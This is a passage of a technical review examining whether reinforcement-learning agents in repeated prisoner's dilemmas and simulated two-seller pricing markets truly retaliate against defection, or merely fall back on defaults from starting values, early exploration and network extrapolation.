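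With C = 1 and D = 0, the inputs are (1, 1, 1) at CC and (1, 1, 0) at CD, so the scores are in the ratio 3 to 2. The table gives the other cases, including one with no bias and a separate indicator input for each state. In every row, training stops when the policy cooperates at CC with probability 0.99. The last column gives the expected total for a partner who defects in every round, with R = 4, S = 0, T = 6, P = 1 and γ = 0.9. A partner who always cooperates would earn between 39.3 and 39.6.

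| Encoding | Relative scores at CC, CD, DC, DD | Chance of cooperating at CD | Chance of cooperating at DD | Total for constant defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1, D = 0 | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 57.7 |
| C = +1, D = −1 | 3, 1, 1, −1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 40.8 |
| C = 0, D = 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 59.5 |
| One indicator per state, no bias | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 37.5 |

The reward and the behavior at CC are the same in all four rows. None of the policies retaliates at CD, meaning that none defects there more than half the time. The first and third barely respond to a defection. The second usually forgives one, but it tends to keep defecting after both players defect, even though mutual defection never occurred in its training.

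The policy with indicators has learned nothing about CD, so it still chooses at random there. A partner nevertheless does worse by defecting. Defecting once and then cooperating earns about 38.1, compared with 39.3 for cooperating throughout. An untrained response can therefore deter defection just by being less cooperative than the behavior it interrupts. The response is still incoherent by the definition used here, because the policy follows every departure from CC with the same coin flip.

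*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares sin(x) with a polynomial that nearly matches it between −π and π but diverges outside that range. With enough noise, no test inside the range can tell the two apart. A network that receives *x* as its input does not continue the wave outside the range. If it receives sin(x) and cos(x) instead, every *x* falls on the same circle as the training data, so the network doesn't have to extrapolate. Choosing the inputs therefore in effect determines how the function continues, and the same holds for a policy's response to a move that nobody makes.

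### What hidden layers add

The weights in these examples act directly on the inputs. For very wide networks, it is possible to calculate the effect of hidden layers as well. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, prove that in the limit of infinite width, the kernel stays constant during Q-learning even as the training data change. They derive a formula for the value of any input *x*. For a period in which the network trains on a batch *X* with fixed targets *y*, it is

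$$Q_t(x)=Q_0(x)+\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\bigl(I-e^{-t\,\Theta(X,X)}\bigr)\bigl(y-Q_0(X)\bigr)$$

Here Q₀ is the function at the start of the period and Θ is the kernel. The starting value stays in the formula, and learning adds a correction made up of the errors on the visited data, weighted by the kernel.

If the agent visits only one state-action pair, the value of any other pair changes by Θ, the similarity between the two pairs, times the change at the visited pair. This is because St-Arnaud and colleagues scale the kernel so that each input has similarity 1 with itself. For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and output zero otherwise, their definitions give a similarity of 1/(2π), or about 0.16, between two inputs that have nothing in common. A second hidden layer raises it to about 0.23. Giving each state its own indicator therefore no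 longer stops changes in one state's values from spreading to other states.

Suppose such a network has one hidden layer, one output per action and starting values near zero. As the value of cooperating at CC rises to 40, the value of cooperating at CD rises to about 6.4. The value of defecting at CD stays near its starting value, because in an infinitely wide network the outputs for different actions don't affect each other, so the agent cooperates at CD. If the network instead takes the state and action together as its input, with one indicator for each combination, as in the set-up of St-Arnaud and colleagues, both values at CD rise by 6.4. The agent then keeps whatever preference its random starting weights gave it there. The choice between these two designs therefore determines whether the agent forgives or responds arbitrarily, even though it doesn't affect what the agent can learn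 on the path.

These numbers describe an idealized network whose kernel stays fixed during training. In a network of ordinary width, the kernel changes. The theory also assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. In a grid world with a key and a locked door, St-Arnaud and colleagues tested whether learning is stable and whether the formula helps exploration. They did not compare the formula's predictions with the values that real networks assign to unvisited states.

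Where the kernel is close to zero, training leaves the starting function almost unchanged. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) relates this to failures on unfamiliar inputs. In its account, inputs whose gradients point in directions missing from the training data receive weak or ambiguous corrections. Its example is a network that learned handwritten digits and then did poorly on printed ones.

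### Data that leave directions out

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, use the same kernel theory to prove that, far from the training data, a two-layer ReLU network's output approaches a straight line along any direction from the origin. The difference in slope shrinks in proportion to 1/distance. In their experiments, the outputs became nearly linear almost as soon as the inputs left the training range, and straight lines fitted to them had an R² above 0.99.

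If the true function is linear, such a network can still be right outside its data, but only if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. When Xu and colleagues broke this condition by holding one input constant during training or restricting some inputs to one sign, errors outside the data became much larger. A pair that always cooperates is a more extreme case, because every input is constant.

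Identical copies that visit both CC and DD have a different gap in their data. Each agent's last move always equals its partner's, so the data can't be used to tell which of the two inputs matters. Xu and colleagues note that correlations of this kind leave some combinations out of the training set, as when camels appear only in desert photographs. A policy that has learned to cooperate at CC and defect at DD might be copying its partner's last move, which is tit-for-tat, or repeating its own, which never retaliates against a partner it has been cooperating with. With the +1 and −1 coding and zero starting weights, equal training in the two states gives both inputs equal weight, so they cancel at CD and the policy chooses at random. If the agent instead learns to cooperate at both CC and DD, the part of Pavlov that identical copies can practice, the updates to each input's weight cancel.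 Only the bias grows, and the policy cooperates everywhere.

In a pricing game, the inputs are numbers rather than one of two moves, so linear extrapolation is easier to picture. If an agent's price rose with its rival's over the range it saw in training, and that pattern continued linearly, the agent would also lower its price in response to a deep cut. In a forced-deviation test, this could look like punishment. Whether the theorem applies depends on how the prices are scaled. If the agent receives prices centered on their average, a deep cut moves the input away from the origin, but if it receives raw prices, the cut moves the input toward the origin, where the theorem doesn't apply.

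### Falling back on a constant

In experiments with larger networks, by contrast, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that a network's outputs tend to approach one constant as inputs become less familiar (*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*). This constant is often close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. With squared error, that prediction is the average of the training targets. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, it is the share of each class in the training data.

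Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets of images and text, with several architectures and three loss functions. Some of the new inputs were altered artificially, for example with noise or blur, and others differed naturally, such as sketches in place of photographs. To measure how unfamiliar the new inputs were, they trained a second model to distinguish them from the training data. The more easily it could do so, the closer the original network's outputs generally were to the best constant.

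In Kang and colleagues' explanation, training makes the weights in each layer respond mainly to a small set of directions that familiar inputs occupy. An unfamiliar input partly misses these directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer and the bias terms determine most of the output. When they removed the input's signal at a late layer, the biases alone produced an output close to the best constant, which is the single output that minimizes average training loss. They also prove, for a simplified class of deep ReLU networks, that an unfamiliar input must lie close to a single direction in each layer to keep a strong signal.

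Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. Images of digits altered to fool the network produced stronger signals than normal images and moved the outputs away from the constant. In a network that estimated people's ages, predictions approached the constant when the photographs were blurred but rose when speckled noise was added. They suggest that this network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore provoke a strong response if it resembles something that mattered in training. A partner's defection could provoke such a response in an agent that learned early on to respond to defections.

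Suppose 99 percent of a policy network's moves during training were cooperative. If its output at CD falls back to a constant, it will cooperate there about 99 percent of the time. This would look like forgiveness in a forced-deviation test, but the agent would be just as cooperative after a hundred defections. The equivalent in a pricing game is an agent that keeps its price high whatever its rival does, as some agents trained with the policy-gradient method PPO do.

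For a network that estimates Q-values, the fallback is less certain, because each action has its own average. Kang and colleagues show how much these averages matter, using an image classifier that could abstain. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The average reward for naming any of the ten classes was −3.5, so a network that predicted rewards abstained more often as the images became noisier. A network that predicted only the correct class almost never abstained, although both did about equally well on familiar images. In the prisoner's dilemma, a value network would fall back on the average target for cooperating and the average target for defecting. If the agent never tried defecting, there is no average for defecting, and the network's output for that action depends on its starting weights and on how its other training has changed that output.

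This prediction probably does not apply to agents that see only the last two moves. Kang and colleagues limit their hypothesis to high-dimensional inputs and leave Q-learning and policy gradients to future work. Their mechanism requires an input with little or no component along most of the directions the weights respond to. An input of two moves has very few directions, and CD differs from CC in only one number. The policy with the +1 and −1 coding is a direct counterexample, because its best constant output is to cooperate but it defects at DD 82 percent of the time.

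Kernel theory supports the same conclusion. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) relates the findings of Kang and colleagues to a result about ReLU networks with very many input dimensions. The kernel of such a network is approximately constant over a region that can include most of the unfamiliar inputs, so each correction would spread about equally across that region and produce similar outputs there. With few input dimensions, similarity varies greatly from state to state, as the four encodings show.

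*Exactness at Inference* (2026) treats the straight-line extrapolation described by Xu and colleagues and the constant outputs described by Kang and colleagues as correct under different conditions. Many input dimensions, normalization layers and outputs limited to probabilities all favor a constant. Without them, a network tends to extend its last straight piece. A policy that has few inputs and outputs probabilities doesn't fit neatly into either case, because its score can continue along a line while its probabilities stay between 0 and 1. It then gives one action a probability near 1, and this need not be the action it took most often in training. The constant is a more plausible guess for agents that receive a game as images or text.

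### What early visits leave behind

These results all take the visited states as given. But in reinforcement learning, the policy determines which states the agent visits, and those it visits early can differ from those it visits at the end. In *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024) derive the consequences for a problem simple enough for exact proofs.

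A controller has to bring a system's state to zero. The state is a list of D numbers that develops according to

$$x_h = A\,x_{h-1} + B\,u_{h-1},\qquad u_h = K\,x_h$$

The matrix *A* describes how the system moves by itself, and *B* describes how the control *u* affects it. The controller *K* starts at zero and learns by policy gradient. The loss is the state's squared distance from zero, summed over H steps, with no penalty on the controls. Training starts from only a few initial states, which leave some directions uncovered, so infinitely many controllers achieve the lowest possible training loss. They all give the same control in the initial states seen in training but can do anything in the uncovered directions, just as the eight policies that cooperate at CC can do anything elsewhere.

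The first result is that the controller stays at zero for states at right angles to everything the system encountered during training, however long training lasts. This happens, for instance, when *A* and *B* leave every direction unchanged, so the system never moves into a new one. Likewise, the policy with one indicator per state keeps its initial response at CD, because the inputs for CD are at right angles to those for CC.

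In the second result, the system explores by itself. Training starts from one direction only, but *A* shifts the state from each direction to the next until it has passed through all D. With a suitable learning rate, policy gradient reaches the lowest training cost in a single step. Compared with a controller that does nothing in unseen directions, its excess cost there is at most

$$\frac{4(D-1)^2}{(H+D)^2}$$

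times as large. With five dimensions this is 0.64 for five steps and about 0.10 for twenty, and it approaches zero as the number of steps grows. If only the first of the D numbers counts toward the cost, the controller is perfect in the unseen directions even with a limited number of steps. All of this learning comes from the first run, in which the untrained controller let the system wander. After the update, the controller brings the training state to zero at once, and the other directions never come up again.

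Razin and colleagues also prove that random systems give some improvement on average after one step, though only with extremely small learning rates. In simulations with five dimensions and five steps, the system that never moved into new directions produced no extrapolation, while the shifting and random systems produced substantial but imperfect extrapolation. They then trained ReLU networks to balance a pendulum upright and to fly a quadcopter to a target. An untrained network barely controls either device, so both fall at first and pass through lower positions. The trained networks almost perfectly handled starting positions below those used in training. To show that training could have ended differently, they changed the objective and obtained networks that did as well from the training positions but failed from the lower ones.

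States that a pair of agents visits only early in training can therefore shape the final policy, even if the agents never return to them. What a network learns while a pendulum falls remains correct because the physics stays the same throughout training, but an agent's partner changes from exploring at random to cooperating. Defecting at CD is the best reply to the random partner and may be a mistake against the cooperative one.

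In the logistic policy, such a leftover could turn into retaliation. Suppose early training leaves the same negative score, −*c*, in all four states, so the agent mostly defects everywhere. Later it learns to cooperate at CC with probability 0.99, which requires a score of 4.6 there. With the +1 and −1 coding, a third of the increase spreads to CD, where the score becomes −*c* + (4.6 + *c*)/3. This is negative if *c* is above 2.3, meaning that the agent defected more than about 91 percent of the time at the end of the early phase. The trained policy then cooperates at CC and mostly defects at CD, DC and DD, like grim trigger. With C = 1 and D = 0, two thirds of the increase reaches CD, and the early agent would have to defect 99.99 percent of the time to leave the same punishment. With C = 0 and D = 1, the whole increase spreads, so no amount of early defection leaves any punishment.

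## Simulations that vary starting values and exploration

A trained agent's response to a defection may come from its starting values, from early exploration or from later learning. Researchers can separate these sources by training agents on the same game many times and changing only the starting values or the amount of exploration. Most of the evidence comes from a simulated market, where an agent defects by undercutting a rival's high price.

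### A market with two sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built the pricing game that many later studies use. Two sellers, each with a unit cost of 1, set their prices simultaneously in every period. At prices p₁ and p₂, the first seller sells

$$q_1=\frac{e^{4(2-p_1)}}{e^{4(2-p_1)}+e^{4(2-p_2)}+1}$$

and earns (p₁ − 1)q₁. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither. If each seller maximizes its current profit given the other's price, both charge about 1.47, the competitive price. They earn most in total at about 1.92, the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues measure collusion by the profit gain, which is 0 percent at competitive profits and 100 percent at monopoly profits.

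Each seller is a tabular Q-learner with its own table and a discount factor of 0.95. It chooses among 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97. Its state is the last pair of prices, so its table has 225 rows, one per state, and 3,375 entries. The exploration rate in period *t* is e^(−βt), so the agents start by pricing at random and do so less and less often. In the main experiment, with a learning rate of 0.15 and β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, the average profit gain over 1,000 sessions was 85 percent.

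### The default price

Calvano and colleagues set the starting value of each price *a* to the discounted profit from charging it forever against a rival who picks one of the 15 prices at random:

$$Q_0(s,a)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{15}\sum_{b}\pi(a,b)$$

Here π(a,b) is the profit from charging *a* when the rival charges *b*. The state *s* does not appear on the right-hand side, so all 225 rows start out identical. An agent therefore charges the same default price in every state where it has learned nothing, and that price is the best reply to a rival that picks prices at random.

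Calvano and colleagues do not report this price, but it follows from their formulas. A rival that prices at random charges 1.70 on average, and the best reply to exactly 1.70 is about 1.57. Averaged over all 15 rival prices, profit is highest at 1.58 (0.314 per period, compared with 0.313 at 1.54 and 0.312 at 1.62).

A switch from a high-price path to the default looks like punishment. Suppose that both agents charge 1.78 and that every other row still has its starting values. If one agent undercuts, both charge 1.58 from the next period on, 11 percent less, and the undercutter loses about 16 percent of its discounted profit. A forced-deviation test would show something like grim trigger, although the starting table contains nothing about undercutting. The agents would also switch to 1.58 if one of them raised its price, so the response would not meet the definition of retaliation. Epivent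 and Lambin found price wars of this kind after price increases.

In the main experiment, however, nearly every entry is updated. Calvano and colleagues calculate that random exploration alone updates each entry about 20 times, which leaves the starting value with a weight of 3 percent. With the fastest-fading exploration they tried, each entry gets 4 such updates, and the starting value still has a weight above 30 percent at a learning rate of 0.25. If these updates occur independently, about 2 percent of entries get none.

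The starting values assume that the agent charges one price forever, which multiplies every difference in per-period profit by 20. A remaining weight of 3 percent on these values therefore contributes 60 percent of a single period's difference, enough to change the agent's choice between two similar prices.

Most of these random visits also come early. An agent reaches a typical off-path entry by chance only if both sellers explore in one period and it explores again in the next, so the probability falls with the cube of the exploration rate. During these visits, the rival is on average still pricing at random three times out of four, whatever β is. Experience with such a rival also favors prices near 1.58 in every state. Early learning can therefore replace the starting values but produce much the same default behavior.

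The agents learn more about states one step from the path. If their prices have settled by period 500,000, the rival will explore any particular price about 2,100 more times, but the agent will try each alternative reply to that price only about 10 more times. If prices don't settle until period one million, these counts fall to about 300 and 0.2, so the agent refines its estimate for the reply it already prefers but has almost no chance to discover a better one.

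The quality of the learned policies reflects this difference. In the main experiment, agents lose on average 0.2 percent of the attainable profit in the states they visit at the end, compared with 1.8 percent across all states.

### Other starting values in the same market

In the online appendix to the same paper, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) repeat the experiment with five other starting tables. They also force one agent to undercut once and record how far the rival lowers its price in the next period. The default prices in the table below follow from their formulas. The last column is a rough estimate, made by converting the profit gain into a common price for both sellers and applying the average cut.

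| Starting values | Default price | Profit gain | Rival's cut after forced undercutting | Rival's new price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit against a random rival (main experiment) | 1.58 | 85% | 12.7% | 1.54 |
| Profit against a rival at the competitive price | about 1.5 | 73% | 10.4% | 1.53 |
| Profit against a grim-trigger rival | 1.89 | 72% | 10.4% | 1.53 |
| Random numbers from 0 to 10 | differs by state | 88% | 11.3% | 1.58 |
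| 5 everywhere | 1.43 | 79% | 11.9% | 1.53 |
| 10 everywhere, no random exploration | 1.43 | 98% | 12.0% | 1.64 |

The 1.43 in the last two rows comes from agents breaking ties between equally valued prices by choosing the lowest. The 1.89 comes from an approximate formula in the appendix, but the simulations used an exact version.

Starting values clearly affect how much the agents collude, but they have much less effect on the response to undercutting. In the five experiments with random exploration, the rival's new price lies between 1.53 and 1.58, although the default prices range from 1.43 to 1.89. This suggests that with about 20 random visits per entry, the starting table does not directly set the punishment. However, all five experiments begin with the same long phase of random pricing, so the response could still be left over from that phase.

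Random starting values produced the least orderly policies. Both agents' on-path behavior was a best reply to the other's policy in 24 percent of sessions, down from 51 percent. Forced undercutting was not profitable in 85 percent of sessions, compared with 94 percent in the main experiment.

### When most of the table stays untouched

Calvano and colleagues also trained agents with 100 prices instead of 15 and left the exploration schedule unchanged. This gives each table a million entries. By their formula, random exploration reaches each entry 0.08 times on average, so it never reaches about nine in ten of them. They note that learning off the path is "inevitably more limited" in this case.

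Forced undercutting was unprofitable in 99 percent of sessions. Punishment should have become less reliable if the agents had to learn it off the path. The rival cut its price by 7.1 percent on average. These agents reached a profit gain of 70 percent, which corresponds to a price of about 1.70, and the default price of 1.58 is 7.0 percent below that. A rival that maximized its current profit against the lowered price would have cut by about 11 percent.

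This match suggests that the agents used the default, but it is based on averages over sessions that ended at different prices. With 50 prices, where about half of the entries get no random visit, the average cut was 5.9 percent, somewhat less than the default implies. A direct test would be to train agents on the 100-price game from several starting tables and check whether the response changes with the default.

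The default cannot explain why the agents raise their prices again, after 23 periods on average. At the start, 1.58 has the highest value in every row, so if the row for the state in which both charge 1.58 were never updated, the agents would stay there. But these starting values also lead the agents to that state early on, so they probably visit it often and learn to raise their prices from there. If so, they resemble the tabular copies in the proof by Bertrand and colleagues, which inherit the punishment and learn only the return to cooperation.

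### Starting values that are too high

Agents can also explore without random moves. If every starting value is higher than any action can earn, trying an action lowers its value, and the agent moves on to another. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) compares this optimistic method with random exploration. It calls collusion genuine if a threat of punishment sustains the high prices, and spurious if prices stay high only because the agents have not learned that undercutting is profitable.

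In this version of the market the products are identical, so the cheaper seller gets all the customers. The unit cost is 1 and customers pay at most 2. When the agents had no memory, and so could not punish, random exploration almost always led to a price of about 1.07, the lowest feasible price above cost, while optimistic starting values led to prices well above cost. With one period of memory, optimistic agents charged high prices even at discount factors near zero, where future punishment carries almost no weight. Randomly exploring agents charged high prices only at higher discount factors, where they eventually earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profit. These agents punished forced price cuts, but optimistic agents that had no memory or hardly valued the future did not.

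The experiment shows that high prices alone are no evidence of a threat. It provides weaker evidence that the randomly exploring agents learned their punishments. Calvano and colleagues call these agents' starting values neutral because they don't encourage exploration. But those values are still the profits against a random rival, which in this market give a default price of about 1.59. The stated exploration rate also fades a hundred times as fast as in the main 2020 experiment. If the agents with memory used that rate, random exploration reached each entry only about 0.2 times on average, and their response to a price cut could be largely the default.

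*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) shows how optimistic agents get stuck at high prices. Its sellers also offer identical products, at a cost of 2 and a monopoly price of 10. In the first simulations they have no memory and count only current profit. Their starting values are random numbers between 10 and 20, all above the highest possible profit of 8. In one version, the agents use the ordinary rule and update only the price they charged. In another, called synchronous, they are given the demand and the rival's price, and update every price with the profit it would have earned. All 100 synchronous runs settled on the competitive price of 2.13 after about 105 periods. Under the ordinary rule, the median price was 8.34, and no run ended below 5.06.

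In one of these runs both agents settled on a price of 8.89. Each earned about 3.4 and could have earned almost 6.8 by charging one step less. But an agent tries another price only if that price has a higher stored value than the current one, and the stored values of all the alternatives had fallen too low. They had fallen in earlier periods, when the rival was often cheaper and the agent sold nothing. The agent had tried the better price then, and its stored value for that price was now out of date.

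Random exploration weakened this effect without removing it. Asker and colleagues added it for 10,000 periods and then switched it off. At the highest intensity, the agents tried every price at least 48 times and the median fell to 4.15. After that many updates, little of the starting values remains. But the agents were still pricing at random 40 percent of the time when exploration stopped, so part of what they had learned reflected random pricing by a rival that had since stopped exploring. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, exploration fades gradually, so the agents have time to correct such values on the path.

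When the agents remember the last prices and have a discount factor of 0.95, starting values can also create a threat. Take a high price H and a low price L. A synchronous agent knows what it would have earned by charging L, but it has no experience of the following period. A pair of such agents stays at H if, for each of them,

$$\pi(L,H)+\gamma\max_a Q\bigl((L,H),a\bigr)<\frac{\pi(H,H)}{1-\gamma}$$

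where (L,H) is the state after the agent alone has charged L. As Asker and colleagues point out, the values in that state come from the random starting draws, or from these and whatever exploration took place. If the rival's own draws lead it to answer L with L, the pair seems to follow a trigger strategy. Nothing makes the two tables agree, however. One agent's draws may deter it from a price cut that the other would have ignored.

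In these simulations, the median price was 6.25 with synchronous updating and 10, the monopoly price, with the ordinary rule. Agents that have memory but ignore the future already reach a median of 8.75, so much of the rise to 10 does not depend on a threat of punishment.

Optimistic starting values lead an agent to visit the states next to the path. Price cuts whose consequences it hasn't seen start with high stored values, so it keeps cutting its price until those values fall. It stops testing a price once that price's stored value drops below that of the best alternative, so the ranking of the rejected prices remains largely accidental. The result can be incoherence as defined here, as in two examples from Asker and colleagues. After a forced cut of one step from a price of 10, the rival's price jumped around for 20 to 30 periods, then became constant in one example and settled into a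 cycle in the other.

The last row of the table above seems to contradict this. Those agents also started with values that were too high and never explored at random, yet forced undercutting was unprofitable in 95 percent of sessions. The two experiments differ in several ways, including whether the products are identical and whether the starting values are random or all set to one constant. Asker and colleagues also picked only two runs to illustrate the response. Still, the results show that not everything optimistic starting values produce is "spurious."

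### Rare visits in the prisoner's dilemma

At a discount factor of 0.2, the learner that Usui and Ueda trained against grim trigger wrongly settled on that strategy after trying defection at CC only once. Its starting values were all zero. If they had all been *q*, one defection at CC would have left the estimate for defecting there at 0.84*q* + 1.2, while the value of cooperating approached 5. For any *q* above about 4.5, the learner would have chosen to defect instead.

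At a discount factor of 0.9, grim trigger is the best reply, and a starting value of zero gives the right policy. A starting value of 60, the highest possible, would give the wrong policy, because the estimate for defection would still be 60 after one defection, while cooperation is worth 40. With only one visit, low starting values favor cooperation and high ones favor defection, regardless of which is correct.

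When two learners face each other and keep exploring, the effect of starting values can be the opposite. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2023) simulated pairs of learners with separate tables for a million rounds, with constant exploration and learning rates between 1 and 10 percent. The starting values equaled the value of either permanent mutual cooperation or permanent mutual defection. The lower start led to fewer cooperative pairs at all the payoffs and discount factors tested, but cooperation began to appear under the same conditions with either start. Schaefer counts a pair as cooperative only if it recovers from mutual defection and neither player exploits the other most of the time. This excludes grim trigger, which never recovers, so starting values affected what the agents would do after a defection as well as how often they cooperated.

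Starting values can still matter after a million rounds. Suppose two agents cooperate throughout, except that each explores 1 percent of the time. Each agent is then in state CD about 5,000 times and tries its less preferred action there about 25 times. With a learning rate of 0.01, that action's starting value still has a weight of 78 percent at the end. If the agents explored 10 percent of the time, each would try the action about 2,500 times, and its starting value would have almost no weight.

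## Forced price cuts and new partners in tabular pricing agents

The simulations leave open whether the response to undercutting keeps prices high in the pricing game. Researchers have tested this by putting trained agents in states their usual partner does not produce. They either force the partner to change its price for one period or replace it with one from another training run.

### What follows a forced cut

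In their 2020 paper, Calvano and colleagues forced one agent to charge the price that maximized its immediate profit for one period. On average over 1,000 sessions, the other agent lowered its price in the next period, and both then gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. The cut reduced the first agent's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent. Cuts of other sizes were also nearly always unprofitable, and a cut that lasted five periods led to a similar price pattern.

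None of the pairs played grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to exploration, because sooner or later one agent would cut its price by chance during training, and two grim-trigger players would then be stuck at low prices for a long time.

Calvano and colleagues read the pattern as a reward-punishment scheme, and they had evidence beyond the prices. Agents that had no memory, or that gave the future little weight, ended up much closer to the competitive price. On the path, both agents played best replies in about half of the sessions, and the average loss was only 0.2 percent. After a small forced cut, both agents next charged even less than the forced price, which Calvano and colleagues call overshooting. This makes sense as a punishment, but it would be unexpected if the system were simply drifting back to its resting point.

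Their own figures allow another explanation. The table below covers sessions in which both agents had settled on the same price. The last column is derived from the other two.

| Settled price | Other agent's cut after the forced one | Its new price |
|---|---|---|
| 1.66 | 8–9% | 1.52 |
| 1.70 | 9–10% | 1.53 |
| 1.78 | 12–13% | 1.55 |
| 1.85 | 15–17% | 1.56 |
| 1.93 | 16–20% | 1.58 |

The settled prices differ by 0.27, but the new prices differ by only 0.06, and the size of the forced cut makes little difference. The agents seem to respond to almost any departure by moving to roughly the same low price. That price is close to 1.58, the default that the starting table and early exploration both favor. If an agent at 1.78 cuts its price only to 1.74 and both agents then move to this low price, they will appear to overshoot even if neither table contains a response designed to punish.

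The same fact weakens another piece of evidence that Calvano and colleagues gave for genuine collusion. Across learning rates and exploration schedules, they found a correlation of 0.76 between how far the other agent cut its price and how much the pair profited from collusion. But if the lower price is roughly fixed, agents with higher settled prices have to cut more to reach it.

The response is not especially harsh either. At a settled price of 1.78, the most profitable one-period cut is to about 1.60. A seller that maximized its current profit would answer 1.60 with 1.53, and the trained agents charge about 1.55. They stop cooperating, but they go below the price that maximizes their current profit only after small cuts, such as a cut to 1.74, where that price is 1.59. A return to maximizing short-term profit can still deter undercutting, since grim trigger relies on nothing more, but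 it requires no special rule for hurting a rival.

### The same test on 1,024 frozen pairs

Den Boer and colleagues objected that averages over sessions could hide many pairs that respond quite differently. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso removed most of this doubt in their 2026 audit. They trained 1,024 pairs in the same market for two million periods each, froze the tables and examined every pair separately. Their collusion index for prices is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. It averaged 0.668, which corresponds to a price of 1.775. If both sellers charged that price, their profit gain would be about 87 percent. These pairs therefore closely resemble the original ones, whose profit gain averaged 85 percent.

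After a forced cut, the other agent lowered its price in 1,013 pairs. In 1,006 pairs, both agents then returned to exactly their earlier prices or price cycle, in 4.7 periods on average. The pattern Calvano and colleagues found is therefore typical of individual pairs.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso next forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, and in 960 pairs the other agent lowered its price, to about 1.51 on average. Epivent and Lambin also found such price wars after increases, as well as agents that settled on outcomes worse than the competitive one and punished departures from them. In one of their experiments, according to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the available prices extended further below the competitive level, and the agents punished moves up toward it. Such punishment keeps a pair at the prices it has settled on, even if both agents would earn more at other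 prices.

The responses to cuts and increases differed slightly. After a cut, the other agent's price fell by 0.303 on average, to about 1.47, compared with 1.51 after an increase. Slightly more pairs responded to cuts than to increases. In the appendix by Calvano and colleagues, punishments are also milder after increases. Retaliation would produce a difference in this direction, but the difference is small, so most of the response does not meet the definition of retaliation used here.

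It could still be part of an equilibrium, as Epivent and Lambin concede, provided that departures do not pay.

### Why the prices come back

When both tables are frozen, each of the 225 states leads to exactly one next state, so the agents must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat the same path from there. The price pair or cycle that repeats is an attractor, and the states that lead to it are its basin. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso followed the path from every state, for the trained pairs of tables and for 1,024 pairs filled with random numbers.

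| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Attractors per pair | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Share of states in the largest basin | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Forced deviations followed by an exact return | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average number of periods until return | 5.1 | 14.1 |

In 89.3 percent of the trained pairs, a single attractor's basin contains all 225 states, so the pair returns to its old prices after any disturbance. The random tables usually do so too. Their attractor counts and largest basin sizes are close to the theoretical values for a random map on 225 states, which has about 3.3 attractors on average and a largest basin containing about 76 percent of the states. Training makes the return faster and more reliable, and it places the attractor at high prices more often.

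Lopes de Moraes and De Losso regard this as their pivotal test, because if prices return after every disturbance, their return cannot be evidence of a rule that responds specifically to undercutting. Calvano and colleagues had reported almost the same result in 2020, finding that in 92 percent of sessions every state led back to the long-run prices. They saw this as a strength because it means cooperation recovers even when both agents deviate at once.

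The number of attractors doesn't determine whether a pair of policies deters defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, two Pavlov players return to mutual cooperation from all four states, and so do two players who always cooperate. Pavlov deters defection if the discount factor is high enough, but always cooperating never does. The difference is in what a defector earns before mutual cooperation resumes.

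The audit also tested the content of the tables. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso took each agent's settled price and looked up how its next price depended on the rival's last one. They compared this reaction with the short-term best reply, which rises steadily with the rival's price. The rank correlation averaged only 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84 across agents. A low correlation does not rule out a trigger strategy, because an agent that answers every departure with the same low price would also have one. But the wide range fits the definition of incoherence, since training runs with the same design produced reactions with opposite slopes.

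They also checked that a table of this size could represent an orderly punishment rule. One hand-built table charges the competitive price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold and otherwise cooperates. Another also charges the competitive price whenever it did so in the last period, so once it starts punishing, it never stops. When a scripted rival undercut for five periods, the first table punished for exactly five periods and the second punished forever. The table format therefore doesn't prevent such rules, but this test doesn't show how likely Q-learning is to find them.

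### A cut that loses money and a plan that makes money

To test whether undercutting is profitable, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso first repeated the original calculation. A forced one-period cut earned 0.035 in extra profit immediately and lost 0.208 in discounted profit afterward. It was unprofitable in 946 of the 1,024 pairs, or 92 percent. They then calculated what an agent could earn if it freely chose all its prices from then on. With the partner's table frozen, this is a single-agent problem with 225 states, which dynamic programming solves exactly. The best plan raised discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best reply, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

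Both results can be true because, after one forced period, the deviating agent goes back to choosing prices from its own table. That table also has off-path entries, and poor choices there can turn a profitable deviation into a loss.

An example, which is not from any of these papers, shows how. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and γ = 0.6, the first player's policy is grim trigger and the second's is tit-for-tat. Both cooperate, and each earns 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5. If an experimenter forces the first player to defect once, the state becomes DC, where both policies defect, and mutual defection continues forever. The first player's total is 5 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 6.5, so defection appears to be a mistake. But if the first player instead cooperates while its partner retaliates, then defects again and keeps alternating, it earns 5 and 0 in turn. Its total is then 5/(1 − 0.36), or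 about 7.8, which is more than it earns from cooperation.

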